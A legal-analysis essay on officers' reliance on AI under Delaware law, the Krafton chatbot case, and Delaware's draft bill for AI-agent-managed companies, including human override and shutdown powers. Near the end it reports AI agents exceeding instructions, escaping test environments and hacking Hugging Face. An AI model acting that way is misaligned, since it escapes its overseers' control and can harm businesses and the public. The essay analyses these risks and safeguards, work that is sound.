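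Officers lack even this protection, because § 141(e) covers only directors and Delaware has no equivalent statute for officers. The Model Business Corporation Act, on which many other states base their law, lets officers rely on employees and advisers. But it too refers to people, and it does not protect an officer who knows something that makes the reliance unwarranted, as the large deposit might.

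A Delaware officer can still argue that relying on the system was reasonable and so not grossly negligent. Petrin suggests a test based on the rules for relying on experts. It would require using the output in good faith, keeping the question within the tool's competence and choosing the tool with care. An officer who can show all this has good evidence that the reliance was reasonable, but not the guaranteed protection that directors get.

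### When an ignored warning becomes bad faith

A single bad order raises a question about the duty of care. Ignoring signs that the system itself is failing can breach the *Caremark* duty of oversight, and a corporate charter cannot remove liability for that breach. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors who set up no reporting system, or ignore its warnings, are liable only if they acted in bad faith, not merely carelessly.

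The McDonald's ruling of 2023 applied this duty to David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. The Court of Chancery held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own area, and must deal with warning signs or report them upwards. An officer may also have to report a particularly serious sign in someone else's area. The suit later failed because the shareholders had not shown that they, rather than the board, should control the company's claim. The decision came from a trial court, and Matera describes the extension of the duty to officers as debated.

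Suppose the frame maker uses cameras and an AI system to inspect its welds. A cracked weld can kill a cyclist, so weld safety is central to the business, as food safety was for the ice-cream maker in *Marchand*. If the system passes a cracked frame and nobody has reason to suspect a problem, the head of manufacturing has not acted in bad faith because, as Matera puts it, nobody can consciously disregard a signal that never appears.

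Three customers then return cracked frames that the system had passed. The head of manufacturing orders a test, which shows that the system misses one crack in five. The officer now knows that the inspections are failing. Filing the results away because a recall would hurt quarterly earnings would very probably be bad faith. Ordering manual inspections and telling the chief executive would not be bad faith, even if the manual inspections also missed a crack.

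CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also by Matera, notes that a fall in the number of alerts may be as worrying as a rise. If the camera system reported 30 cracks a month until June and two a month since, the welders may have improved or the system may have stopped detecting cracks. A growing gap between its results and customers' complaints would suggest that the system is missing cracks. But an officer who wrongly believes that the welders have improved is at worst careless.

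In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that because incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have been published, a company using agents knows or ought to know that such harm can happen. They say the same of agents that staff use without the company's approval. Their argument rests largely on negligence law and on Australian directors' duties, where "ought to know" can be enough. It is much weaker under Delaware's duty of oversight, where the test is actual knowledge. An officer who reads that an inspection system failed in another factory has good reason to test their own company's system. Doing nothing would look careless, but proving bad faith would probably take a more specific warning, such as a notice that the other factory used the same software.

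The duty of oversight also mainly concerns illegality and safety. In *Segway v. Cai* (2023), the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that a former president had failed to address problems with customers and the company's accounts, because the duty does not cover everyday business problems. An officer who ignores the tubing supplier's deposit would therefore probably not be liable for failed oversight unless there were also signs of something like bribery, but might be liable for gross negligence.

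### When the board has ordered deference

Under Delaware's statute, the bylaws and the board's resolutions determine what officers do. Suppose the frame maker's board resolves that officers must carry out the purchasing system's decisions. The board has not abdicated, because it can repeal the resolution at any time. It may also have a good reason for the resolution. If officers see warning signs in 60% of unsound decisions but also in 30% of sound ones, a decision with a warning sign has less than a 10% chance of being unsound, and the officers' overrides are costing the company money.

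The chief operating officer now notices the large deposit. A 24% chance of an expensive mistake does not make the order unlawful, so overriding it would breach the officer's duty to follow the board's instructions. The business judgment rule would probably not protect the officer, since the board had reserved that decision for itself. If the order was sound, the company could try to recover the $3 million from the officer. If it was unsound, there would be no loss to recover, but the board could still dismiss the officer for disobedience.

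The officer should still tell the chair about the deposit before the order goes out and ask for permission to hold the order. If the board replies that it should proceed, the order becomes an ordinary human instruction, and the officer can carry it out with a clear conscience. An officer who says nothing and lets the order through may breach the duty to inform the board, even while following its resolution exactly. A chief executive who also sits on the board can raise the matter there and vote on it.

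When no director can be reached, the officer may act on a reasonable belief about what the board wants, which leaves some room for interpretation. Directors who told officers to stop second-guessing the system's choice of suppliers presumably did not mean that officers should pay a deposit to a firm that filed for bankruptcy this morning. The case is harder when the unusual deposit is the only warning sign, because the board knew that the system sometimes errs and chose to accept those errors. An officer who treats every doubtful sign as an unforeseen case would in effect be ignoring the board's resolution.

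### The chief executive who planned with ChatGPT

*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026) is the best-known Delaware decision about an executive who acted on an AI system's advice. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue grew enough. The contract left three of the studio's leaders in control of its operations, including launch dates, and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for specified causes such as intentional dishonesty.

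By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release a sequel, and Krafton forecast that the extra payment would be $191.8 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought he had made a bad deal and feared looking like a "pushover". He told a colleague that being a pushover could even breach a director's fiduciary duty.

In early June Krafton's head of corporate development warned Kim that dismissing the leaders for cause would probably not cancel the payment and might lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also said the payment would be difficult to cancel. He kept trying to avoid the payment and, at the chatbot's suggestion, set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a settlement or take over the studio. The chatbot also wrote a strategy in case the talks failed, which was to win over the fans, lock down the studio's access to its sales platform and collect material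 for a legal defence.

Krafton followed most of these recommendations and dismissed all three leaders on 1 July, saying they planned to release the game too early. In court it dropped that reason and accused them of hiding their reduced roles and downloading company data. Will found that the new reasons were pretexts and that Krafton had breached the contract. She ordered it to reinstate the studio's chief executive and extended the deadline for earning the extra payment by 258 days. She left damages for a second phase.

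The court decided a contract dispute, so it did not rule on whether a chief executive may take strategic advice from a chatbot or how carefully he must check it. Krafton would still have lost if a consultant had written the plan. The court was also not asked whether Kim breached his duties to Krafton, which would normally be a question of Korean law because the company is South Korean.

Kim had already chosen his goal when the chatbot helped him pursue it. His colleague and the chatbot initially gave him much the same unwelcome answer, but he kept looking for a way around it. The chatbot's output included only one objection before it produced the plan. The case is a warning to companies that count on an AI adviser to restrain their chief executive.

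The clearest lesson is that an officer's exchanges with an AI system can become evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) stresses that the chatbot sessions helped to show that the stated reason for the dismissals was false. Kim's messages to colleagues revealed the same motive, and he admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant chats. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive may have to hand over prompts in litigation, because the privilege for legal advice may not cover them if no lawyer was involved. An officer who asks a system "What would make this supplier fail?" before overriding it therefore leaves a more helpful record than one who asks for reasons to justify a cancellation already decided on, which would be damaging.

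### The moral crumple zone

In Elish's 2019 account, the human in a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the organisation behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a control-room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

A right to override can create such a zone inside a company. The frame maker could give its chief operating officer the power to cancel any of the system's forty daily orders, but only a minute to review each one and no access to suppliers' accounts. If a supplier then collapses, the board can say the officer could have stopped the order. Delaware law makes this arrangement rather attractive to directors. They can invoke § 141(e) when they rely on people who vouch for the system, and exculpation against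 claims on the company's behalf. The officer can invoke neither, and the board usually decides whether the company sues.

The officer would still have a decent defence. Gross negligence is hard to prove against someone who had only a minute to read an order, and bad faith is harder still. The officer is more likely to lose their job and professional reputation than to be held liable.

The usual reply to Elish's worry is that records, time and authority can turn a nominal override right into a real one, making it fair to blame the person who holds it. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly supports this reply. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had the authority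 to brake, and investigators concluded that she would probably have had time if she had not been looking at her phone. She therefore deserved some of the blame, but that does not explain why prosecutors charged no one else.

Records help show who was responsible only if they capture the conditions under which the officer decided. A log that reads "approved by COO, 09:14" makes the officer look responsible. If it also recorded what was on the screen, how long the officer had to decide and whether anyone answered a request for the supplier's accounts, it might show that the company was responsible instead. Officers who ask for more time or information should do so in writing, because the request may later be their best evidence.

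Time is expensive, but the company need not spread it evenly. Giving the officer an hour for every one of 1,000 orders would take 1,000 hours. Giving an hour only to those with a warning sign would take 125 and would cover 30 of the 50 unsound orders. The officer could then fairly answer for how those 125 turned out to have been examined. It would be unfair to hold the same officer responsible for the 20 unsound orders that gave no sign, since the company chose not to have anyone examine them. (Whether people stay alert while watching a system that is nearly always right is a question for the evidence on human overrides.)

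Authority means that the officer can hold an order without asking permission, and without being punished even if three out of four held orders turn out to have been sound. A company that marks managers down for mistaken overrides takes away the power their job description gives them.

Petrin would move liability away from individuals. He expects companies to answer for harm from their AI systems whether or not any person was at fault, and managers to answer mainly for putting suitable processes and controls in place. This would spare the officer who had a minute per order. It might also protect the head of manufacturing who filed away the weld test, so officers should remain personally liable for knowingly ignoring a danger. In other cases, a company that won't give an officer the time and information an override requires should stop calling that officer a safeguard, and the people who chose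 to run the system without a safeguard should answer for that choice.

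## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by an AI agent

In every company discussed so far, someone with legal authority can overrule the AI system, even if nobody ever does. Delaware officials have drafted a bill for a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), that would not need directors or officers. It would have one owner, and an AI agent would manage the business.

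The latest public text appears to be the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June 2026. A state committee produced it, and no legislator had introduced it by early December. It would allow companies managed by an AI agent (AICs) only within a regulatory sandbox, a temporary experiment in which the state supervises selected companies and can exempt them from some of its rules.

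### One member and an AI manager

The owner of an AIC is called the member. The draft lets either an individual or a Delaware business entity be a member, but only entities may apply to join the sandbox, and the applicant must be the member of the AIC it forms, so for now every AIC would belong to another company. The headline of *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026) mentions a single human, who would presumably be the member representative. The representative is an individual who acts for the member, and the AIC must give their contact details to the firm that receives its legal papers. The draft does not require the representative to understand the agent or watch what it does.

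The member designates an AI agent as manager. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes its own decisions to pursue set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The manager runs the business and must record its every action. It must follow the operating agreement, which contains the AIC's internal rules, and keep to the purpose stated when the member formed the company. That purpose can be any lawful one except banking.

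The draft makes the AI manager of an AIC an agent of the company in the legal sense, so its instructions would be the company's own and would bind a clerk without an officer's authorisation. In an ordinary company, an order from software binds a clerk only if an officer has authorised it.

A committee chaired by Delaware's Secretary of State would decide which companies join the sandbox. Its ten voting members would include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court. Each test could last up to 24 months. An AIC could do business only with other organisations. Before dealing with one, it would have to disclose that the test is temporary, that the state does not endorse it, and where to complain.

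### Where people keep control

The draft gives nobody an express power to veto or reverse the agent's individual decisions. Most of the powers it gives people concern the agent or the company as a whole.

| Power | Who holds it | Effect on the agent's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's structure, abilities and training (§ 81-205(c)) | Member | Changes later decisions |
| Change the AIC's stated purpose (§ 81-202(a)) | Member | Can take a line of business away from the agent |
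| Manage the AIC while it has no manager (§ 81-301(d)) | Member | The member decides everything, but must designate a new agent within 30 days |
| Sue in the AIC's name (§ 81-702) | Member | The agent cannot start a lawsuit |
| Read all the AIC's records (§ 81-705(a)) | Member | None directly |
| Dissolve the AIC (§ 81-601(a)(2)) | Member | Ends the business after a winding-up |
| Suspend or end the test and order the AIC dissolved (§ 8009(e)) | The Secretary of State or a deputy, as Sandbox Administrator | Ends the business |
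| Dissolve the AIC for cause (§ 81-601(a)(4)) | Court of Chancery, if a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General applies | Ends the business, unless the court chooses a milder remedy |

Changing the agent is the most flexible of the member's powers. If the agent keeps buying from an unreliable supplier, the member can remove that supplier from the agent's options the same day. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the member has to amend it only if the summary becomes wrong. The change affects only later decisions, so orders the agent has already placed still bind the AIC.

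Under § 81-702, only the member may sue to enforce the AIC's rights. If a customer does not pay, the agent can send reminders, but a person acting for the member has to decide whether to go to court. The plan's supporters describe the rule differently. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC can sue at its agent's direction, and John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that an agent could file lawsuits.

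The draft deals with stopping the agent mainly through the application to join the test. An applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent when the test ends, or sooner if the state ends it. It must also describe its emergency measures for halting unauthorised activity, and explain how it would then meet its obligations to business partners or transfer them to someone else. This planning is closer to the EU AI Act's "safe state" than an off switch alone would be. But the draft has no rule on when the member must stop the agent during the test.

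The draft comes closer to a binding-by-default rule for single decisions, because the member has no general right to cancel them. The member has much wider powers over the whole system. The member may alter the agent or close the company at any time and for any reason, without having to show an emergency or misconduct by the agent.

### Whether the operating agreement could add a veto

Suppose an AIC sells replacement batteries for electric bicycles, and its member wants the operating agreement to bar the agent from shipping any order worth more than $50,000 without the member's approval. No court has interpreted the draft, so the clause's validity has to be judged from the draft's text.

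Section 81-301(b) supports the clause because it requires the manager to follow the operating agreement. That duty would have little point if the agreement could not limit the manager's actions. Section 81-205(a) also lets the agreement set the member's rights, and the right to approve large shipments appears to be one of them.

Two other provisions suggest that a veto clause in the operating agreement would be invalid. Section 81-301(a) gives the management of the business to the AI agent "except as provided in this chapter", and § 81-205(d)(4) forbids the operating agreement to vary any part of § 81-301. A veto in the agreement arguably moves a management decision from the agent to the member, and the exception covers only powers that the statute itself provides. Laster's reasoning about consent requirements in *Moelis* supports this reading. The AIC draft also lacks the provision in Delaware's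 statute on limited liability companies (LLCs) that directs courts to give the greatest possible effect to what the parties agreed, which might have led a court to uphold the clause.

A court would probably allow a veto over a few large or unusual transactions, since the agent would still manage the business within a limit. A veto over every shipment would be much harder to defend. It might also leave the AIC with no manager, because software that needs a person's approval for every decision does not act "without routine human supervision" and so might no longer meet the definition of an AI agent.

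The member could avoid the argument by building the veto into the software. Section 81-205(c) expressly lets the member change the agent's abilities, so the member could configure the agent to hold any order above $50,000 until it receives an approval code. Skyfall AI's policy engine already works roughly like this. The member would have to keep the summary in the operating agreement correct. The sandbox committee, which may attach conditions when it admits a company, could also require such a limit.

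An operating agreement might also be able to reduce the member's powers. The agreement cannot alter the court's power to dissolve an AIC, but the draft does not protect the member's own right to dissolve it in the same way. The draft also lets the agreement set the conditions for its own amendment. A member could therefore try to promise not to close the company for two years, or not to amend the agreement without the agent's consent. Such a promise could not remove the member's technical ability to terminate the agent, because the member had to swear to having that ability before joining.

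### What it costs the member to intervene or stand by

The draft's liability rules affect whether a member would want to use override powers. As in an LLC, a member of an AIC is generally not liable for the company's debts. Section 81-303(c) adds that, as long as the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time, the member is not liable under agency law or merely because the AIC was the member's instrument.

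To have adequate capital, the AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its kind of business. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or securities it can sell quickly. The draft has the Secretary of State set the minimum.

Suppose the minimum is $500,000 and the battery company has assets of $2 million, including $600,000 in cash, against liabilities of $1.2 million. Its assets exceed the required $1.7 million, so it passes. Then a battery fire leads to a claim that will probably cost $400,000. The requirement rises to $2.1 million, and the company is $100,000 short. If the agent keeps shipping batteries before the member puts in more money, people hurt by those later shipments can argue, but would still have to prove, that the AIC was merely the member's tool.

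It is unclear how far the shield protects the member against a very large claim. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the corporate law scholar Ann Lipton doubts whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended. The capital rules give one reason to share her doubt. Section 81-402(b) requires the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and § 81-403(c) lets creditors enforce that duty. If a court awarded $12 million to the victims of a fire, the battery company would owe $13.2 million and need more than $13.7 million in assets. Read literally, the draft would make the member add the missing $11.7 million. Yet § 81-303(a) rules out the member's liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise".

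A court would have to reconcile these provisions. If the duty to add capital prevails, the member has good reason to watch the agent closely. If the shield prevails, the member can lose only what it has already put in, so it has less reason to stop the agent from taking risks. The legislature should settle which provision prevails before anyone forms an AIC, because the draft's effect on safety depends heavily on it.

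The liability shield has two express exceptions, which apply even if the AIC has enough capital. A member is liable if it "used" the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" to include violations where the person should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, so carelessness can be enough. A member is also liable if it "caused or allowed" the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

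If the agent starts trading cryptocurrency with the battery company's cash, a member who notices and does nothing loses the shield, because the member has "allowed" the agent to act outside the company's purpose. If the agent sells batteries the member knows are dangerous, it is still acting within that purpose, so doing nothing would remove the shield only if it meant the member had "used" the AIC to break the law. The draft gives members a clearer reason to check what business their agent is in than whether it runs that business safely. A narrower purpose, such as "batteries that have passed the required fire tests", would help.

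Intervening is also risky, because Section 81-302(c) leaves a member open to liability under other laws for its own conduct. If the member takes over and orders a faulty batch shipped, an injured cyclist can sue the member for its own negligence. If the agent ordered the same shipment while the member was not watching, the cyclist would have to show that the member had been negligent in some other way, perhaps in how it set up the agent. A cautious lawyer might advise the member to stay out of daily business but monitor the logs.

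The member also owes the AIC duties of care and loyalty under § 81-405, which would probably require it to look into signs that the agent was ruining the company. But the draft lets only the member sue in the AIC's name, so the member would have to sue itself to enforce these duties. A court-appointed receiver or a later owner might be able to enforce them. The duties also affect the member directly, because the AIC must normally cover the costs of claims against its member, but not if the member's own breach of these duties caused them.

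### What the law would presume about the agent

Some legal claims, such as fraud, depend on what the defendant knew or intended. If no person at an AIC read a message before it went out, there might be nobody whose state of mind could support a victim's claim. Section 81-103 addresses this by presuming that both the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would foresee.

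Suppose the battery company's agent has a test report showing that one battery in three overheats, but tells a chain of shops that the batch passed. The AIC would have to show that it did not know what its agent had on file, and the shops would not have to find a person who had read the report.

The words "can derive" could reach much further, because a capable AI model can work out a great deal from public information if asked the right question. The AIC might therefore count as knowing things its agent never had any reason to consider. Courts would presumably let the AIC rebut the presumption, but the draft does not specify how. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the Canadian law firm Fasken, also notes that nobody knows how the presumptions would work in practice.

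The presumptions cover the agent and the AIC, but not the member. The law could therefore treat an AIC as knowing that its batteries were dangerous without treating the member as knowing it. Because the member may read every record, a claimant could still argue that the member should have known what was in the logs. That argument would be strong if the logs had ten entries a day and one was a clear warning, and weak if they had 50,000 a day.

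### A shipment that the contractor believes is unsafe

At 11:00 the battery company's agent tells a storage company to send 2,000 batteries to shops at 15:00. The warehouse manager sees that several batteries from the same batch have swollen and thinks they could catch fire.

The storage company can refuse, but it has to rely on its contract and general law, because the draft gives contractors no right to refuse. It would have a strong case if sending the batteries were illegal, and American transport rules restrict shipments of damaged lithium batteries. If the storage company is wrong about the danger, the AIC could claim damages for the delay. The agent may also ask another warehouse to ship the rest of the batch.

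The warehouse manager should therefore report the swelling. Telling the agent gives the AIC knowledge of it. Telling the member, whose contact details the AIC must disclose in advance, gives the member that knowledge too, which makes it harder for the member to claim ignorance later. The storage company may also complain to the Sandbox Administrator, or to the Attorney General if the matter concerns a breach of law or consumer protection. The draft does not forbid the AIC from ending the contract in response.

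If the storage company ships the batteries and one burns down a flat, the company can be liable for its own negligence. Section 81-303(c) shields the member from liability under agency law for what others do at the AIC's direction, but no provision protects the people or companies that carry out those directions. The AIC also has a duty to cover legal costs only for members. The storage company could negotiate a similar promise from the AIC, but it would be worth no more than the AIC's assets. If the fire caused $3 million of damage and the AIC had $800,000 left after its other debts, the victims would have good reason to pursue the storage company for the rest.

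The member can cancel the shipment if it has a valid veto or has built one into the software. Otherwise it can change the agent so that it no longer ships that batch, and tell the storage company to wait. § 81-301(d) may also allow the same result. If the member switches the agent off at 11:10, the AIC has no manager and the member must run the business. The member can then cancel the shipment itself at 11:15 and designate a manager again later.

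This workaround carries some legal risk. The draft does not expressly let the member remove the manager, although its requirement that the agent can be terminated suggests that the member may do so. The member must also designate a "new" agent, and it is unclear whether the old one qualifies after being switched back on. A member that corrects the fault first would be in a stronger position. It would be much simpler to add a sentence to the statute allowing the member to cancel a decision before it takes effect.

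Dissolving the AIC would be a clumsy way to stop the order for 2,000 batteries, because dissolution would not by itself cancel it. A dissolved AIC may keep trading for a reasonable time while it winds up its affairs. The member would be in charge of the winding-up and could then cancel the order.

The Sandbox Administrator may suspend the test immediately and order the AIC dissolved, but has no express power to block one shipment. To suspend the test, the Administrator must have reasonable grounds to believe that the "sandbox participant" is doing something wrong, such as committing a crime or harming Delaware residents. This leaves a gap, because the draft defines the participant as the company that owns the AIC. If the agent acted alone, the owner could argue that it had itself done nothing. The drafters probably meant to cover the AIC's conduct as well, since some of the grounds concern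 activity outside the AIC's authorised purpose. The committee can also add grounds by rule, but naming the AIC and its agent in the statute would be better.

An owner may appeal a suspension to the sandbox committee, which the Secretary of State chairs, even if the Secretary suspended the test. The draft rules out court review after that. This lets the state act quickly in an emergency but leaves little protection for an owner whose agent did nothing wrong.

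The Attorney General could instead apply to the Court of Chancery, which may order a remedy short of dissolution. The best remedy in this case would be an order to keep the batteries in the warehouse until someone tests them. The court can act within days, or faster in an emergency, but probably not between 11:00 and 15:00 unless someone calls the Attorney General at once. For the first few hours, the batteries will stay in the warehouse only if the storage company refuses to release them or the member intervenes.

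### How the idea reached Delaware

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American law already allows software to control a company. A person would form an LLC, write an operating agreement that requires the LLC to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw, leaving the LLC with no members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept the last step.

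Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, agreed with Bayern about the law and found the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that such companies would be most successful at crime, because there is no person to punish. He also thought governments could not easily stop them, because governments often cannot tell who controls a company and compete with one another for incorporation business.

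Daniel Gervais and John Nay took a more hopeful view in *Science* in 2023. They proposed putting AI systems into legal entities so that people harmed by a system would have someone to sue. Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that turns laws and regulations into instructions for AI systems. In 2026, he and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, became the plan's best-known advocates.

The draft rules out Bayern's ownerless company as a form of AIC, because an AIC dissolves once it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change that. An AIC's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase, which partly addresses LoPucki's worry about companies that hide who controls them. But anyone can still try Bayern's method with an ordinary LLC outside the sandbox.

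Delaware's legislature created a commission on AI in 2024 and in 2025 asked it to work with the Secretary of State on a sandbox for AI agents. At that stage, according to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that they had "way more questions than any kind of answer". The target for a first text was January 2026, according to Delaware News, the state's press service, but the draft arrived in June. Zeberkiewicz, who wrote most of it, is a partner at a Wilmington law firm that often helps draft the state's company statutes.

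### The dispute over the draft

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that businesses will use autonomous agents whatever lawmakers do, so a ban would fail. If the United States offers no supervised legal form, they expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. An AIC would have a name, some capital and a record of what its agent did. They add that a temporary experiment would let the state learn before deciding on permanent law.

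The fear of offshore competition has some basis. According to Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved*, Argentina's president has announced a plan for companies that AI systems own and run without regulation. However, an owner who wants to avoid supervision will not apply to Delaware's sandbox, which has audits and capital requirements. The sandbox might keep careful companies in the country, but those companies were the least likely to avoid supervision anyway.

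A business already answers for the software it uses, as Air Canada did for its chatbot. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that produced the draft, therefore overstated the problem when he told a June meeting that nobody is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. Often, though, the victim can't find a defendant, or the defendant doesn't have enough money to pay. An AIC would help with both problems, but it would also protect the company behind the agent, which might otherwise have had to pay as well.

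Critics object mainly to that trade. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and warned about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state wanted to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. But Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. These last two accounts are compatible, because the draft defines where liability falls by placing most of it on the AIC rather than its owner.

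Hoffman's first objection is strong. A business can already form an LLC, have a manager hand most decisions to software, and enjoy limited liability. An AIC would add clear permission to operate without a human manager, more protection against claims based on agency law, and possible exemptions from Delaware's rules. But its owner would have to meet capital requirements, allow state inspection and pay an annual tax of $1,000. Few companies may find that attractive, in which case the experiment would produce little evidence but also do little harm.

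Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, objects that the state has no overall plan for dealing with damage AICs might cause. He also told WHYY that the proposal does not show how willing officials would be to admit dangerous businesses. He has grounds for concern, because the draft excludes only banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" but added that he did not think any company would try it. The committee could refuse such an applicant, and an agency can block exemptions from the rules it enforces. But a list of excluded activities would be safer than relying on the judgment of whoever sits on the committee.

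Fasken notes that people in business also fear losing their jobs, reputation or liberty, but these fears don't deter software. Its commentary raises the possibility of compulsory insurance or a guarantee from the parent company. Either would help the victims of the battery fire. Under the present draft, the AIC may have $800,000 to pay them, and its owner may dispute that it has to add more.

Other critics distrust the state's motives. Representative Frank Burns, a Democrat in the state legislature, sees the liability shield as a way to raise more money from companies and expects it to encourage the use of riskier AI models. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company could add to that. The sandbox itself would raise very little, since even 10,000 AICs would pay only $10 million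 in annual tax. The state would gain substantially only if the form became permanent and popular.

Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this" because so many businesses incorporate there. That is a good reason for Delaware to study companies run by AI agents, but it does not show that their owners need protection while the state does so.

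Reports of agents escaping from test environments increased the opposition over the summer. In July a swarm of agents in a cybersecurity test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Callahan replied that those incidents involved technical sandboxes, which contain software, whereas Delaware's would be a legal one. He compared the difference to that between a firewall and a fire code, and said that nobody abandons the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The comparison is fair as far as it goes. But Delaware's safeguards depend on technical controls too, since the owner must be able to terminate the agent and the agent writes the records that officials would inspect. (Whether suspected rogue behaviour should trigger special powers is a separate question.)

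### Congress's inquiry and the bill's prospects

In late October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, Comer feared that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use state rules to shut out competitors. He asked for documents since January 2025, including officials' conversations with consultants and their "internal AI chat logs", and set a deadline of 9 November.

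Comer's questions about Norm Ai are reasonable. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan was announced by the official who would run the scheme and the head of the company helping to build it. The state paid Nay's company $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The sum is small, but the state had declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying the company. Nay does not sit on the committee that produced the draft.

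Meyer's only public answer appears to be a remark that week. He questioned why a congressman from Kentucky was writing to him five days before an election, and said that Delaware would wait for "the political winds" to die down.

Later accounts of the plan include safeguards that are not in the June draft. Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the drafting committee, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs of an AIC's actions. Fasken describes limits written into the agent's software and says the agent would have to check each action against them in advance. This check could work as a veto if the agent had to wait for a person whenever an action came close to a limit. Officials would have to add both safeguards by amendment, by rule or as conditions of entry.

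The draft names the 153rd General Assembly, whose session ended on 1 July, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026). Griffith said in October that the state's AI commission still had questions and had not yet sent the text to the governor or the legislature. Lawmakers return in January 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax and fees, it needs votes from three-fifths of each chamber's members.

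## Whether human overrides make decisions better

Lawmakers often assume that a person who can overrule an AI system will correct its mistakes. The EU AI Act requires such a power for high-risk systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes similar reasoning by the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, which accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. People who want an AI system's decisions to be binding tend to assume instead that overrides mostly replace good decisions with worse ones.

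Testing either assumption requires comparing people who can overrule an AI system with the system on its own. Many studies compare only people who have an AI tool with people who don't. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes two hiring experiments in which some recruiters saw reports of AI-led interviews and others saw only CVs. Candidates shortlisted by the recruiters who saw the reports passed the final human interview at rates 17.5 to 20 percentage points higher. This is a good reason to show recruiters the reports, but it isn't evidence about whether recruiters should be free to reject what the reports suggest.

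### People with AI compared with AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average the combination beat people alone, but it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely results typically vary, and researchers usually call a gap of 0.2 small.)

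Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate at two different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They judged whether hotel reviews were fake correctly 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. If so, people get worse at overriding an AI system as it becomes better than them at the task, which is also when a company is most likely to let it decide.

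Most of those experiments used older programs that sort cases into categories, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers 420 papers and is limited to generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. The estimate of that gap comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few papers had tested the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so the result is hard to blame on outdated technology.

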